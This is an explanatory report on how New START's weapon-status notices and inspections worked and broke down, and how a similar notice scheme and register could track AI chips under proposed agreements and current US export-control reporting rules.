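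The number of notifications did not fall as the arsenals shrank. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported 1,800 in the first year, which leaves an average of 2,150 a year for the next eleven, while the number of launchers and bombers fell by about a fifth. The inspection pause that began in March 2020 would, if anything, have reduced the number of notifications. Routine work on the remaining weapons may have affected the number more than the size of the arsenals did, but confirming this would require yearly totals.

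These averages are a rough guide to how often a weapon changed status. The total of 25,449 overstates the number of status-change notices because it includes flight plans, lists of inspectors and other messages that reported no change in any weapon. But it can also undercount changes, because one notice could cover many weapons. When a submarine with 24 tubes went into overhaul, its owner could report all 24 missiles in one message.

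## How notices were checked, and what was lost when they stopped

Each country wrote the notices about its own weapons. A Russian officer could have reported that a missile had gone to a repair facility when it was still in its silo, and the notice would have looked just like a true one. The serial numbers and running totals caught lost messages and typing errors, but they would not have exposed a careful liar, who would have kept them consistent.

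Lying was risky because the other side could check a false notice. If a country reported moving a missile to a repair facility but left it in its silo, inspectors visiting the facility would find one missile fewer than declared. The country could put another missile there under a false number, but that missile would then be missing from its own declared location. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes this approach, in which governments exchange information and then send inspectors to confirm it, as common to treaties since the 1980s.

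### Satellites and identifiers

Article X of the treaty let each government use satellites and other remote sensors to check the other's compliance. Both promised not to interfere with those sensors or hide weapons from them, but crews could continue their usual concealment practices at missile bases and shelter weapons from the weather.

Satellites were good at spotting slow outdoor work, such as a transporter parked beside an open silo. They could not show whether a closed silo held a missile, or which of several identical missiles lay under a depot roof. A notice supplied that information, and inspectors could use the missile's identifier to check it.

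Under the *Annex on Inspection Activities*, a missile's owner marked it with a number, using its own technology and choosing the number's size, but could never change the number. Crews put the number on the missile's first stage and copied it onto the canister or container. After loading the missile, they also copied the number onto or near the launcher. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* describes launchers as having their own identifiers, but the Annex required only this copy of the missile's number.

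Inspectors could therefore read a number without opening anything, but they often had to trust that the stage inside had the same number. An owner could also have painted one number on two missiles without being caught until inspectors found both. The treaty made finding both somewhat more likely by letting a team go straight from one site to another. The team leader did not have to name the second site until the end of the first visit, and the hosts then had 24 hours to get the inspectors there.

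### One inspection, step by step

New START allowed 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons (Type One) and eight at other sites (Type Two). A Type One inspection could have checked the invented notice that a Russian crew had loaded a missile into silo 17 on 10 June 2014, bringing the base's total to 46.

The American center tells Moscow at least 32 hours in advance that a team is coming, but not which site it will inspect. Up to ten inspectors land at Moscow or at Ulan-Ude in Siberia, and within four hours the team leader hands the escort a form naming the type of inspection and the site. Until then, Russian officials know only that the team will visit one of a few dozen declared sites. They could use the time to move something, but they would have to guess which site the team had chosen, and satellites might see the move.

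Once the team leader names the base, its staff must freeze movement, keeping containers, canisters and vehicles that could hide a missile inside the inspection site. A diagram that Russia has already supplied shows the site's boundary and its road and rail exits. The freeze does not cover vehicles on the roads between separate parts of the base until they arrive at one of those parts.

At the base, the hosts declare how many warheads each of the 46 missiles carries. The inspectors compare the number of missiles with their own record, the March inventory plus every notice since. A difference is not necessarily a violation. If the crew had loaded a 47th missile two days before the visit, Russia would still have three days to report it.

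The team then picks one missile, in this case the one in silo 17. The inspectors read the identifier at the launcher and check it against the notice of 10 June. The hosts expose the front of the missile, usually with each warhead covered to protect its design, and the inspectors count the objects there. If the hosts claim one of them is not nuclear, the inspectors can test it with a radiation detector.

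The inspectors could also read the number on every spare missile that was at the base's maintenance facility when the freeze began. A Type Two inspection applied the same rule to a whole storage depot or repair facility. If the database listed 30 spare missiles there, the team could read all 30 numbers and see whether any were missing or unexpected. An inspection could therefore test every notice that affected which spare missiles were currently at the site, but it tested only one of the 46 deployed missiles. Even so, an owner hiding extra warheads could not know in advance which missile the inspectors would choose.

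New START inspectors could not visit undeclared sites. The Heritage Foundation's *New START*, a critique from a conservative American think tank, complains that little of START I's verification system survived. The 1991 treaty had allowed inspections of suspect sites and had kept American monitors permanently at the Votkinsk plant, where Russia assembled its mobile missiles. New START relied instead on identifiers and 48 hours' notice before a missile left the factory.

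The Obama administration replied that 18 inspections a year would be enough because Russia had only about 35 sites to inspect, compared with about 70 in the former Soviet Union. That addressed the criticism that there were too few visits, but not the one about undeclared sites. For those, the United States had to rely on its satellites and spies.

The State Department counted 328 inspections under the treaty. Nearly all took place in the nine years before March 2020, an average of about 36 a year for the two countries combined, which was the most the treaty allowed.

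### The dispute over converted submarines and bombers

Russia's main complaint about American compliance concerned weapons that the United States had reported as converted. To meet the limit of 800, the US Navy disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines, 56 in all. The Air Force altered 41 B-52H bombers so they could carry only conventional weapons. Washington notified Russia of the conversions and stopped counting the tubes and bombers.

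When the limits took effect on 5 February 2018, Russia's Foreign Ministry said it was unable to confirm that the altered tubes could no longer launch missiles or that the altered bombers could no longer use nuclear arms. Russian officials argued that the alterations could be reversed. They also objected that the United States did not count its four training silos.

Whether the United States was in compliance depended on the disputed items. Kristensen (2018), in *After Seven Years of Implementation, New START Treaty Enters Into Effect*, reported that the United States had 652 deployed and 148 non-deployed launchers and bombers, exactly the 800 allowed. Adding the 56 tubes, 41 bombers and four training silos would have brought the total to 901.

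The United States replied that its conversion methods met the treaty's requirements and that it had reached the limits. It had a strong procedural case, because the treaty did not require a party to get the other side's approval for its conversion method. But the Protocol also required that a converted tube be incapable of launching a ballistic missile, and it did not specify how difficult the conversion had to be to reverse. A tube that a shipyard could restore in a few months might meet that requirement and still worry the other side.

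Russia's concern had a military basis. Kristensen noted that the United States had 125 more deployed launchers and bombers than Russia, and that Russian officials often complained about how many extra warheads US launchers and bombers could carry. Trident missiles can carry up to eight warheads each, so the 56 tubes, if restored and filled, could have held up to 448 warheads.

The two governments extended the treaty in 2021 without resolving the dispute, and Russia repeated the complaint when it suspended participation in 2023. More notices would not have helped, because the governments agreed on which items the Americans had altered but disagreed about whether the alterations were permanent. An owner who reported 10,000 AI chips as permanently disabled could expect the same objection unless outsiders could see why nobody could restore them.

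### How the system broke down

Inspections stopped first, and the notices continued without them for almost three years.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Both governments pause inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic |
| 8 August 2022 | Russia temporarily exempts all its sites from inspection |
| November 2022 | Russia postpones a meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission in Cairo |
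| 31 January 2023 | The State Department finds that Russia is violating the treaty by refusing inspections and the meeting |
| 21 February 2023 | President Putin announces that Russia is suspending its participation |
| 28 February 2023 | Russia formally notifies Washington and stops sending notices and data |
| 14 March 2023 | Washington tells Russia that the suspension has no legal force |
| 1 June 2023 | The United States begins withholding its own notices |
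| 5 February 2026 | The treaty expires |

The 2020 pause was mutual and meant to be temporary. When Washington tried to resume inspections in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Moscow replied that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching the United States while American inspectors could still reach Russia. The United States denied this. The treaty allowed a government to exempt a site temporarily, but Russia used that provision to exempt all of its sites subject to inspection.

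At the average rate of about 2,100 notices a year, the two sides exchanged roughly 6,000 between March 2020 and February 2023. Inspectors could not check any of these on the ground. Satellite checks were still possible, and each side's six-monthly inventory still had to match the notices it had sent. But the same government produced both the inventory and the notices, so they could match even if both were false.

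After Russia stopped sending notices, the United States continued for three months, then withheld its own in what the State Department called a lawful countermeasure. Washington had already proposed an emergency meeting of the Commission in March, but Moscow had rejected it. Russia said throughout, including in December 2024, that it would observe the limits on numbers, but it would not discuss American doubts about its compliance or provide information to settle them.

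Accounts differ on whether an informal understanding followed the treaty's expiry. Two days after it expired, in the arms-control podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* reported that the United States and Russia had no treaties, tacit arrangements or talks on strategic arms. If there was a deal, its six months ended in August 2026.

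The Shenzhen summit has so far produced no replacement. On 20 November, Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) quoted Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, as seeing no grounds for formal nuclear arms control talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well. Xi did propose a crisis-communication mechanism for the three powers, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

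New START has ended, but the United States and Russia still have an older agreement to announce missile launches in advance, and both Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers still exist. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) suggests extending launch notices to China. China already has such an agreement with Russia and voluntarily warned the United States before two missile tests in the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026. The paper considers a limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers for all three countries far more ambitious.

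Launch notices are easier to keep because they also benefit the country that sends them, by lowering the risk that its rival will mistake a missile test for an attack. Moving a missile into a repair facility carries much less risk of that kind, so a government that no longer wants its rival to count its weapons has little reason to report the move.

### What the notices had shown

Before the treaty took effect, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee predicted that it would give the United States a reasonable understanding of where Russia based each missile and bomber, and whether it was deployed or in maintenance. In a passage quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the committee added that the United States would learn each weapon's "deployment and maintenance routine" over time. That routine would be hard to reconstruct from satellite pictures alone, because missiles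 of the same type look alike.

In February 2019 General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, testified that the monitoring system gave the United States visibility into Russian forces, according to the Congressional Research Service. Secretary of State Antony Blinken said much the same when the treaty was extended in 2021, naming data exchanges and inspections in particular. Both were speaking about the whole system, and Blinken was also defending a decision his government had just made, so their statements are weak evidence of how useful the notices were by themselves.

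The State Department's report on 2024 is more useful because by then the United States had gone without the information for nearly two years. It says that notices, data exchanges and inspections had supplied facts about Russian weapons that satellites and other remote sensors could not provide alone.

Even without that information, the United States had high confidence that Russia had not gone far over the limits in 2024. But it could not say whether Russia had stayed under 1,550 warheads all year, and thought Russia might have slightly exceeded that limit for part of it. The department called this a serious compliance concern, though it did not find that Russia's noncompliance threatened US national security.

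Russia's last declarations show why the doubt was narrow but hard to remove. Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* (2025) gives 1,474 deployed warheads for March 2022. Six months later Russia declared 1,549, one below the limit. A rise of 75 in half a year was not unusual, since the total changed whenever a submarine entered or left overhaul. But from then on a rise of two would have put Russia over the limit, and Washington no longer had the notices that helped it follow such changes.

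The notices alone would not have settled the question, because they did not include warhead numbers. The State Department acknowledged that even if inspections, data and notices had all fully resumed, some uncertainty about the exact number would have remained, but it called the information "uniquely valuable" for judging compliance. Its report does not separate the contribution of the notices from that of the inspections and data.

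The United States also lost track of some of Russia's retirements. The State Department could give no figures for them in 2024, and said that without the notices it had lost "a principal means" of learning which Russian weapons had been converted or eliminated. A satellite image might show a missile case cut in two, but without an identifier analysts could not be sure which missile to cross off the list.

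Independent analysts lost less when the notices stopped, because the two governments had never published them. The analysts had relied on the totals published from the six-monthly exchanges. In 2018 Kristensen used those totals to infer that Russia had taken warheads off some of its missiles to meet the limit, although the totals did not show which ones. By the time the treaty expired, the last Russian total was 41 months old.

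## A status scheme for AI chips, and the draft agreement that comes closest

Before governments could exchange notices about AI chips, they would have to agree on what counts as a change of status, as the United States and Russia did for missiles. No government has published such a scheme. The closest text is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work toward AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a chip register and strict rules for moving chips, but it does not sort chips into statuses.

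### Seven statuses

New START's definitions are a good starting point because they were mostly based on facts that outsiders could check, such as whether a launcher held a missile. The table applies the same approach to chips. A data hall is the room in a data center where the racks run.

| Status | Deciding fact | Event that triggers a notice | Who would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made | Has an identifier and is still at the plant that packaged it | Leaves the plant | Packaging company and chip designer |
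| In transit | Has left one listed site and not reached the next | Departs or arrives | Sender, carrier and recipient |
| Stored | Is at a listed site but not in a working rack position | Arrives at the site or comes out of a rack | Warehouse or data center operator |
| Installed | Is in a server in a rack that stands in its place in a data hall | Technicians mount the server, or put the chip into a mounted one | Data center operator |
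| Removed for repair | Is at a listed repair site | Arrives or leaves | Operator and repairer |
| Converted or restricted | Cannot do what the agreement limits, because of a change that outsiders can check | Owner completes or undoes the change | Whoever made the change |
| Destroyed | Is beyond restoring, and a witness has confirmed it | Witness signs a certificate | Owner and witness |

The first row follows New START, which covered a missile from the time it left the factory. Scher and colleagues would start earlier, by monitoring the plants that make a chip's processor and its high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged beside the processor. Their aim is to prevent anyone from building an unmonitored supply chain.

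A chip would count as in repair only at a listed repair site, however broken it was. Data center staff can test servers on the premises, but a chip on their workbench would count as stored. If owners could declare chips broken at any location, they could keep a reserve of working chips under that label, and other governments would have to test the chips to find out.

The last column shows a practical difference between chips and missiles. A Russian missile had one owner, the state, from the factory to its destruction. A chip may pass from a packaging company to a server maker, a distributor, a data center operator and a repairer, often in different countries, and each company sees only its own step. A government would have to collect reports from all the companies on its territory before it could send a notice. If it had five days, as under New START, and gave its companies three, its officials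 would have two days to check and combine the reports.

The scheme must also make someone responsible for a chip that disappears between two companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip. If a chip goes missing, the latest holder on record is responsible. A seller would then have a reason to report each sale promptly, because it would be liable until it did.

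### Chips, servers or racks

A limit on computing power has to count chips and weight them by type, because eight new chips can do far more work than eight old ones. Scher and colleagues use the H100-equivalent, which they define as 989 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit number format. But technicians and truck drivers mostly handle servers and racks, so a notice that listed only chips would not match what they move.

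Counting racks would keep the paperwork short, with only about 280 entries for the 20,000 chips in the opening example if they were in the densest racks. But racks hold different numbers of chips, and an owner could remove servers from a rack without changing the rack count. Counting servers has the same weakness on a smaller scale, since an eight-chip server with two chips missing looks the same from outside as a full one.

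New START handled missiles in sealed canisters by requiring a copy of the missile's number on the canister, and the same approach would suit servers. A chip register could list every chip by its own identifier, together with the server that holds it. When a server moved, the owner would report the server's number, and the receiving government would update the location of all eight chips in its copy of the register. A chip would need its own entry only when it entered or left a server. Moving 20,000 chips would then take 2,500 entries at each end instead of 20,000.

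The drawback is that the receiving government has to trust that each server still holds the chips on its list. Inspectors could open a sample of servers, as New START's inspectors opened one missile per visit. A chip-level list makes that check useful because the inspectors would know which eight numbers to expect in each server.

### One faulty chip in an eight-chip server

In this invented example, a server in a data center holds chips 1 to 8, and chip 9 is a spare on a shelf in the same building. Chip 5 fails. The third and fourth columns show the status of chips 5 and 9 after each event, and the last column shows when a notice would be due under a five-day rule.

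| Date | Event | Chip 5 | Chip 9 | Notice due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Chip 5 fails | Installed | Stored | None |
| 4 March | Technician swaps the two chips | Stored | Installed | 9 March |
| 10 March | Chip 5 leaves for the repairer | In transit | Installed | 15 March |
| 13 March | Chip 5 arrives | Removed for repair | Installed | 18 March |
| 2 June | Repairer destroys chip 5 before a witness | Destroyed | Installed | 7 June |

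The operator would not have to report the failure itself, just as a faulty missile still in its silo requires no notice. The operator could report the departure and arrival of chip 5 together by 15 March, so one failed chip would result in three messages.

The service contract might also call for replacing the whole board of eight chips. In that case 16 chips would change status, and seven working chips would go to the repairer along with the broken one. A repair site could gradually collect thousands of working chips, which is a good reason to count chips in repair toward any cap on the total, as New START counted empty launchers toward its limit of 800.

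Several companies could have a claim on chip 5. Suppose a cloud company runs the data center, a finance company owns the server, and the manufacturer replaces failed chips under warranty and keeps the old ones. Chip 5 then passes from the cloud company to a carrier and on to the manufacturer's repairer, and the manufacturer becomes its owner. The register would mainly need to record the holder, who can show the chip to an inspector. It would also need to record the owner if governments wanted to count the chips each company controls.

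When chip 9 replaces chip 5 in a server, it should keep its own number, just as a replacement missile kept its own identifier when it took over a silo. If chip 9 took chip 5's number, chip 5 would drop out of the register while it still existed, and a repairer could fix and sell it with no record of the sale. With separate numbers, the site has eight installed chips before and after the swap, and both governments know where chip 5 went. Even if governments counted every slot as full, as START I did with its launchers, the register would still have to track chip 5 when it left the building.

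### What the MIRI draft requires

Scher and colleagues have a different aim from New START's negotiators. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations. That is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, and a twentieth of Belfield's figure for OpenAI's GPT-4. The register would let inspectors find the chips and check how they are being used. The four researchers accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

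Article V of the draft applies to "covered chip clusters", meaning any set of chips in one place, or joined by a fast enough network, with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or the memory of more than 16 H100s. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one building would be exactly at the limit, and adding a third would bring them under the rule. Owners would have to keep covered clusters at declared facilities that are open to inspection. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to bigger sites and use them remotely.

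The table compares Article V with New START. The Coalition Technical Body is the agency that would run the system.

| Matter | MIRI draft | New START |
|---|---|---|
| First inventory | Within 120 days | Within 45 days |
| Full update | At least every 90 days | Every six months |
| Identifiers | Serial or other unique numbers "where available" | One for every missile and bomber |
| Move to another site | At least 14 days' notice | Usually within 5 days after |
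| Approval of a move | Technical Body must approve first | None |
| Watching a move | Inspectors may attend | Satellites |
| Change of status within a site | No notice | Within 5 days after |
| Broken items | Treated as working until the Technical Body certifies destruction | Counted until converted or eliminated, unless beyond economic repair |
| Destruction | Under supervision, with a certificate | By the owner, who usually then displayed the remains |
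| Small holdings | Outside the register up to 16 H100-equivalents | No exemption |

New START required a few advance notices, but even then the sender only had to inform the other side. The treaty forms that the U.S. Department of Defense publishes have no approval field in any notice about a weapon. Consent appears in forms on other matters, such as inspectors' flight plans and lists of inspectors' names.

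The best argument for the draft's stricter rule is that a large cluster could finish a banned training run within hours. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, would take two years to reach the banned 10^24 operations. That is about 280,000 chip-hours, so 20,000 H100s working equally efficiently would need about 14 hours. If a government learned of the chips' arrival five days later, the run could already be over. With 14 days' notice, inspectors could be at the new site when the chips arrived.

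Prior approval would also give each government power over the other's industry. The draft lets every member of its Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, veto the Technical Body's decisions. In principle, Beijing could stop an American company from moving servers between two of its own data centers. Refusals should be rare, because Article VI presumes approval for sales and transfers within and between member countries. But New START gave neither side such power over the other's missiles, and a government willing to report its chip movements might well refuse to ask permission for them.

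Replacing the faulty chip would be slow under the draft's rules. If the operator's government gave notice on 3 March, the day chip 5 failed, the chip could not leave until 17 March. Without a spare on the premises, the replacement would also have to wait 14 days, as the emergency exception covers only safety and security. Operators would therefore keep more spares beside their racks. New START, by contrast, kept spare missiles out of the silo fields.

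A repair workshop with three eight-chip servers on its benches would count as a covered cluster and have to register. The draft also bars anyone from salvaging or reselling parts of decommissioned chips without the Technical Body's permission. That rule is sensible, because a satellite cannot confirm that something as small as a chip has been shredded. But the draft has no procedure for repair, and treats sending chips to a workshop like any other transfer.

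### What the draft leaves out

Article V requires no notice when technicians take a server off a shelf and mount it in a rack in the same building. Its register covers location, type, quantity, identifiers and the links between chips, but has no entry for whether a chip is in use. Inspectors might be able to infer from the links that the server had been installed, but only at the next update, up to 90 days later.

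The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues doesn't require a notice when chips move from shelf to rack, but this gap matters less there than it would in some other treaties. The draft treats chips that share a building as a covered cluster whether they are on shelves or in racks, and Article VII provides for continuous checks on how owners use them, for example by resident inspectors and cameras. If the Technical Body cannot tell what a cluster is doing, the owner must switch it off, and inspectors must keep confirming that it is off. To address stockpiling, the draft includes a possible limit on yearly chip production. But a treaty that capped installed chips and had no resident inspectors would need the notice, because moving a chip from shelf to rack would raise the number counted under the cap.

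Article V has two other gaps that would matter under any version. It sets no limit on how long a transfer may take, while New START allowed 30 days. It also requires notice of "any planned transfer of AI chips", which read literally would include one researcher selling a single H100 to another, but the commentary on the article says the draft stops short of registering every loose chip and every sale. An annex would have to settle which reading applies.

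The threshold of 16 is a compromise. Scher and colleagues chose it because 16 chips would need two years to reach the banned level, and because few individuals own that many, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They also expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find. They suggest that governments might start with sites of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents and work down, though this would give a cheating state more time to hide its smaller sites.

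### Other proposals for a chip register

Belfield's chain of custody is part of a plan to extend American export controls into a wider agreement, under which only countries with adequate AI oversight could import the most advanced chips. Companies would log each transfer of a chip from fabrication to destruction. He thinks a first version could rely on reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC (the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips), Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. He argues that random audits would probably be enough to catch diversion, because anyone training a leading model needs so many chips.

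*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes two records. In the first, chipmakers would report the number, specifications and sales of the chips they make. The second would follow each chip from the factory, recording its serial number, owners, transfers and declared use. The records are meant to reveal hidden clusters, for instance when a chip registered to one laboratory is reported active in another region. The paper acknowledges that companies make millions of portable chips a year, so the system would have to be automatic.

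Both plans record who has a chip and where it went, and the second also records the holder's stated use for it. Neither has a separate entry for a chip that its holder takes out of storage and installs. Their main concern is smuggling, and a smuggled chip is a problem whether it is stored or installed.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report by Scher and Thiergart (2024), suggests a system that would depend less on the owner's reports. Inspectors could count the chips at each declared data center once and install cameras to confirm that none leave. A notice would then mainly explain a departure that the cameras had already recorded. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, because the supply chain is narrow and developers may soon be able to spread one training run over many small sites.

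### Where the missile comparison fails

A chip in a rack has more possible states than a silo, which either holds a missile or doesn't. The chip may have no power, or it may have power but no connection to other servers. Without a network, the eight chips in one server can still work together to answer users' questions with a finished model, but 2,500 such servers could not combine to train a large model.

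Governments would have to choose which of these facts makes a chip "installed". Power is closer to what they care about, but an operator can turn thousands of chips on or off from a keyboard, perhaps several times a day. A network connection can change just as easily, through the settings of a network switch. Mounting or removing a server takes physical work and happens seldom, and an inspector can see whether a server is mounted. Mounting is also the closest match to New START's rule, which ignored whether the missile in a silo could fly.

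The mounting test would treat a site whose racks are ready to turn on the same as one whose racks are waiting for a substation that may take a year or more to build. A register could add a field to mark sites without a power supply, and satellites could partly check those entries. A cap on installed chips would also give owners a reason to leave chips in storage until the power arrived, which would make the count more accurate.

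Under the MIRI draft, a chip's treatment also depends on what other chips are nearby. If an operator brings a third eight-chip server into a building that already has two, all 24 chips come under the register, although 16 of them have not moved. New START counted a missile regardless of what was in the next silo. The draft's rule keeps hobbyists and small laboratories out of the system, but a company with small sites could enter or leave it by moving one server. The draft forbids owners from splitting up or rotating chips to avoid the rule, so inspectors would have to judge why someone had moved a server.

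The "restricted" status is the least secure of the seven. Scher and Thiergart describe one promising restriction, in which a group of perhaps 128 chips has fast links within the group but only very slow links to the outside. The group could run a finished text model but could not usefully join a large training run. The owner could undo the restriction by connecting a faster cable, so inspectors would have to keep watching. Russia similarly wanted more assurance about the American submarine tubes.

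The restriction could also fail without any change to the hardware. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which developers trained large models to similar performance with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed. Unlike a converted missile tube, which stayed converted when missiles improved, a group of chips that could not take part in large training runs when its owner sent the notice might be able to do so two years later. Governments would therefore have to keep reviewing which restrictions still justified the status.

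## What governments already require to be reported about AI chips

No government reports its AI chips to a rival, but several collect reports about them from companies. The United States requires the most reporting, through its export controls. Governments that wanted a chip register would probably start from these reports.

The table lists the seven main reporting duties as of the end of November 2026. A sale or a border crossing triggers five of them. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs).

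| Duty | Standing | Who reports | What triggers it | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US report on chips for American companies in five countries | In force | Exporter or later seller | Shipment or transfer | Monthly |
| US license for data centers serving Chinese and other restricted companies | In force | Supplier or data center operator | Shipment, or a new use of installed chips | Before either |
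| US license for H200-class chips for China | In force | Exporter | Shipment to China | Before export |
| Malaysian permit for American AI chips | In force | Exporter or shipper | Export or transit | Before the shipment |
| EU data center reports | In force | Data center operator | Running a large data center | Yearly |
| Malaysian disclosure law | Planned | Data center operator | Importing GPUs and using electricity | Not yet settled |
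| US Chip Security Act | Bill in Congress | Exporter | Learning that a chip is in the wrong place | Promptly |

### Monthly reports on chips for five countries

Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed an American license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of those countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, set this requirement in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). According to the rule, these countries present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, meaning that chips end up with buyers the US government wants to exclude.

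The rule also addresses a newer problem. Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, could rent time on them in Southeast Asian data centers, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

The five-country rule requires no license if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but the transaction must then go into a monthly report. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, first assigns this duty to the recipients and later to the exporter. The second version seems to be right, since Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also assigns the reporting to the exporter, or to whoever later re-exports or transfers the chips. The company that runs the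 chips would therefore not usually file the report.

National Law Review (2026) lists the fields each report must contain. The table compares them with the fields in New START's Format 3, the form for reporting a change in a missile's status.

| Information | US monthly report | Format 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Everyone in the transaction, with their ultimate parents | Sending government |
| Type of item | Export classification code, product name, product code and computing performance | Type, category and any variant |
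| Individual identifier | None | One for each missile or bomber |
| Place | Ultimate destination and any additional end users | Name and coordinates |
| Number | Quantity in the transaction | Change and new total |
| Status | None | Deployed or non-deployed |
| Date | Date of the transaction | Date of the change |
| Deadline | First business day of the next month | Within five days |

The US report covers ownership better than Format 3 does, though ownership hardly mattered for missiles. But every chip of one model has the same product code, so an inspector who found an H100 in a warehouse could not tell from the reports whether the exporter had declared it. The reports are also slower. A chip that leaves on 1 December 2026 need not appear in one until 4 January 2027, 34 days later.

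The Bureau of Industry and Security already requires some exporters of high-performance computers to report serial numbers, under the special reporting rules in *15 CFR Part 743*. The same part requires foundries that make advanced chips for certain designers to file reports, which gives the Bureau some information from the start of the supply chain.

### The 12-million threshold

The November rule also created a worldwide license requirement for data centers that supply computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement applies when the computing power supplied exceeds 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP).

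TPP combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

Multiplying by the numbers' length in bits keeps a chip from scoring higher just because it works on shorter numbers, which are easier to process. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800 (300 × 16). If a chip scores differently at different lengths, its highest score counts, according to a copy of the official notes published by the customs broker Gomsa (2026). The score excludes the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros.

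An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Dividing 12 million by that gives 758 chips, close to the roughly 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites from TechCrunch. An operator could rent out at most 94 eight-chip servers without crossing the threshold.

A threshold of 758 chips is about 47 times the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100s. If 16 chips would take two years to reach the draft's banned training level, 758 would take about 15 days. The Bureau is trying to stop companies from renting large clusters, and a threshold suited to that purpose would be too high for a register meant to catch every chip that matters under the MIRI draft.

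Operators cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several connected sites, because the rule counts together "linked data centers" that share computing resources. It is less clear whether different customers are also counted together. National Law Review describes the limit as applying to access for "a company", while Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) refers to "entities". If the limit applies to each company separately, an operator could rent 700 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies without a license. Morrison Foerster advises companies to address the threshold and the counting method in their comments to the Bureau, due by 19 January 2027.

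### When installed chips change use

Under the worldwide requirement, a license can become necessary long after the chips have arrived. Suppose a data center operator in Thailand rents 2,000 H100s to local banks. If it later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer, it must first get a license from the Bureau, even though the chips stay where they are. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement applies to whoever holds the chips, including a company that had no part in the original sale.

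According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers who ship without a license must warn the recipient that such a use will require a license and that the company using or transferring the chips must obtain it. The warning creates an obligation but no US government record, because the supplier sends it to the customer.

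Of all the duties in force, this one is the most similar to a status-change notice, with the advantage that the report arrives before the change. But it concerns who uses the chips, which New START never had to cover for missiles. The operator does not have to report moving chips from a warehouse into a rack, or raising the Chinese developer's share from 300 chips to 700. The published summaries also do not mention a report when a licensed customer leaves.

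Suppliers must also collect information about a data center's customers and their owners, and be able to produce it. If the data center refuses to provide this information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. The Bureau can therefore ask for much information that it does not routinely receive.

Data centers that were already serving restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show users, are excepted if the supplier files a report giving the customer's name, the computing power and the checks it has made. This exception is uncertain because, as Katten points out, such operators need a license after 90 days anyway according to the rule's introduction.

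The Bureau also claims that an older control already required a license wherever a restricted company bought the chips or remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power. It encourages companies that broke this rule to disclose it, though Morrison Foerster considers some of the Bureau's claims about past arrangements contestable. The Bureau's position may discourage reporting, because an operator that describes its customers accurately could be supplying evidence against itself. A Russian officer who reported a missile in repair under New START did not face this risk, because repair was lawful.

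### Selling H200-class chips to China

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on some sales to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal. Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* puts the ceiling for this treatment at a TPP of 21,000. The H200, which has the same processing speed as the H100, is well below that, while Nvidia's Blackwell B200 is above it at about 36,000.

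The exporter must supply most of the information with its application. An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chips' capabilities, but it may test a sample from each batch, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The exporter's total shipments of a product to China and Macau may be at most half the amount it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. For example, if Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s to customers for use in the United States, it could send up to 200,000 to China and Macau.

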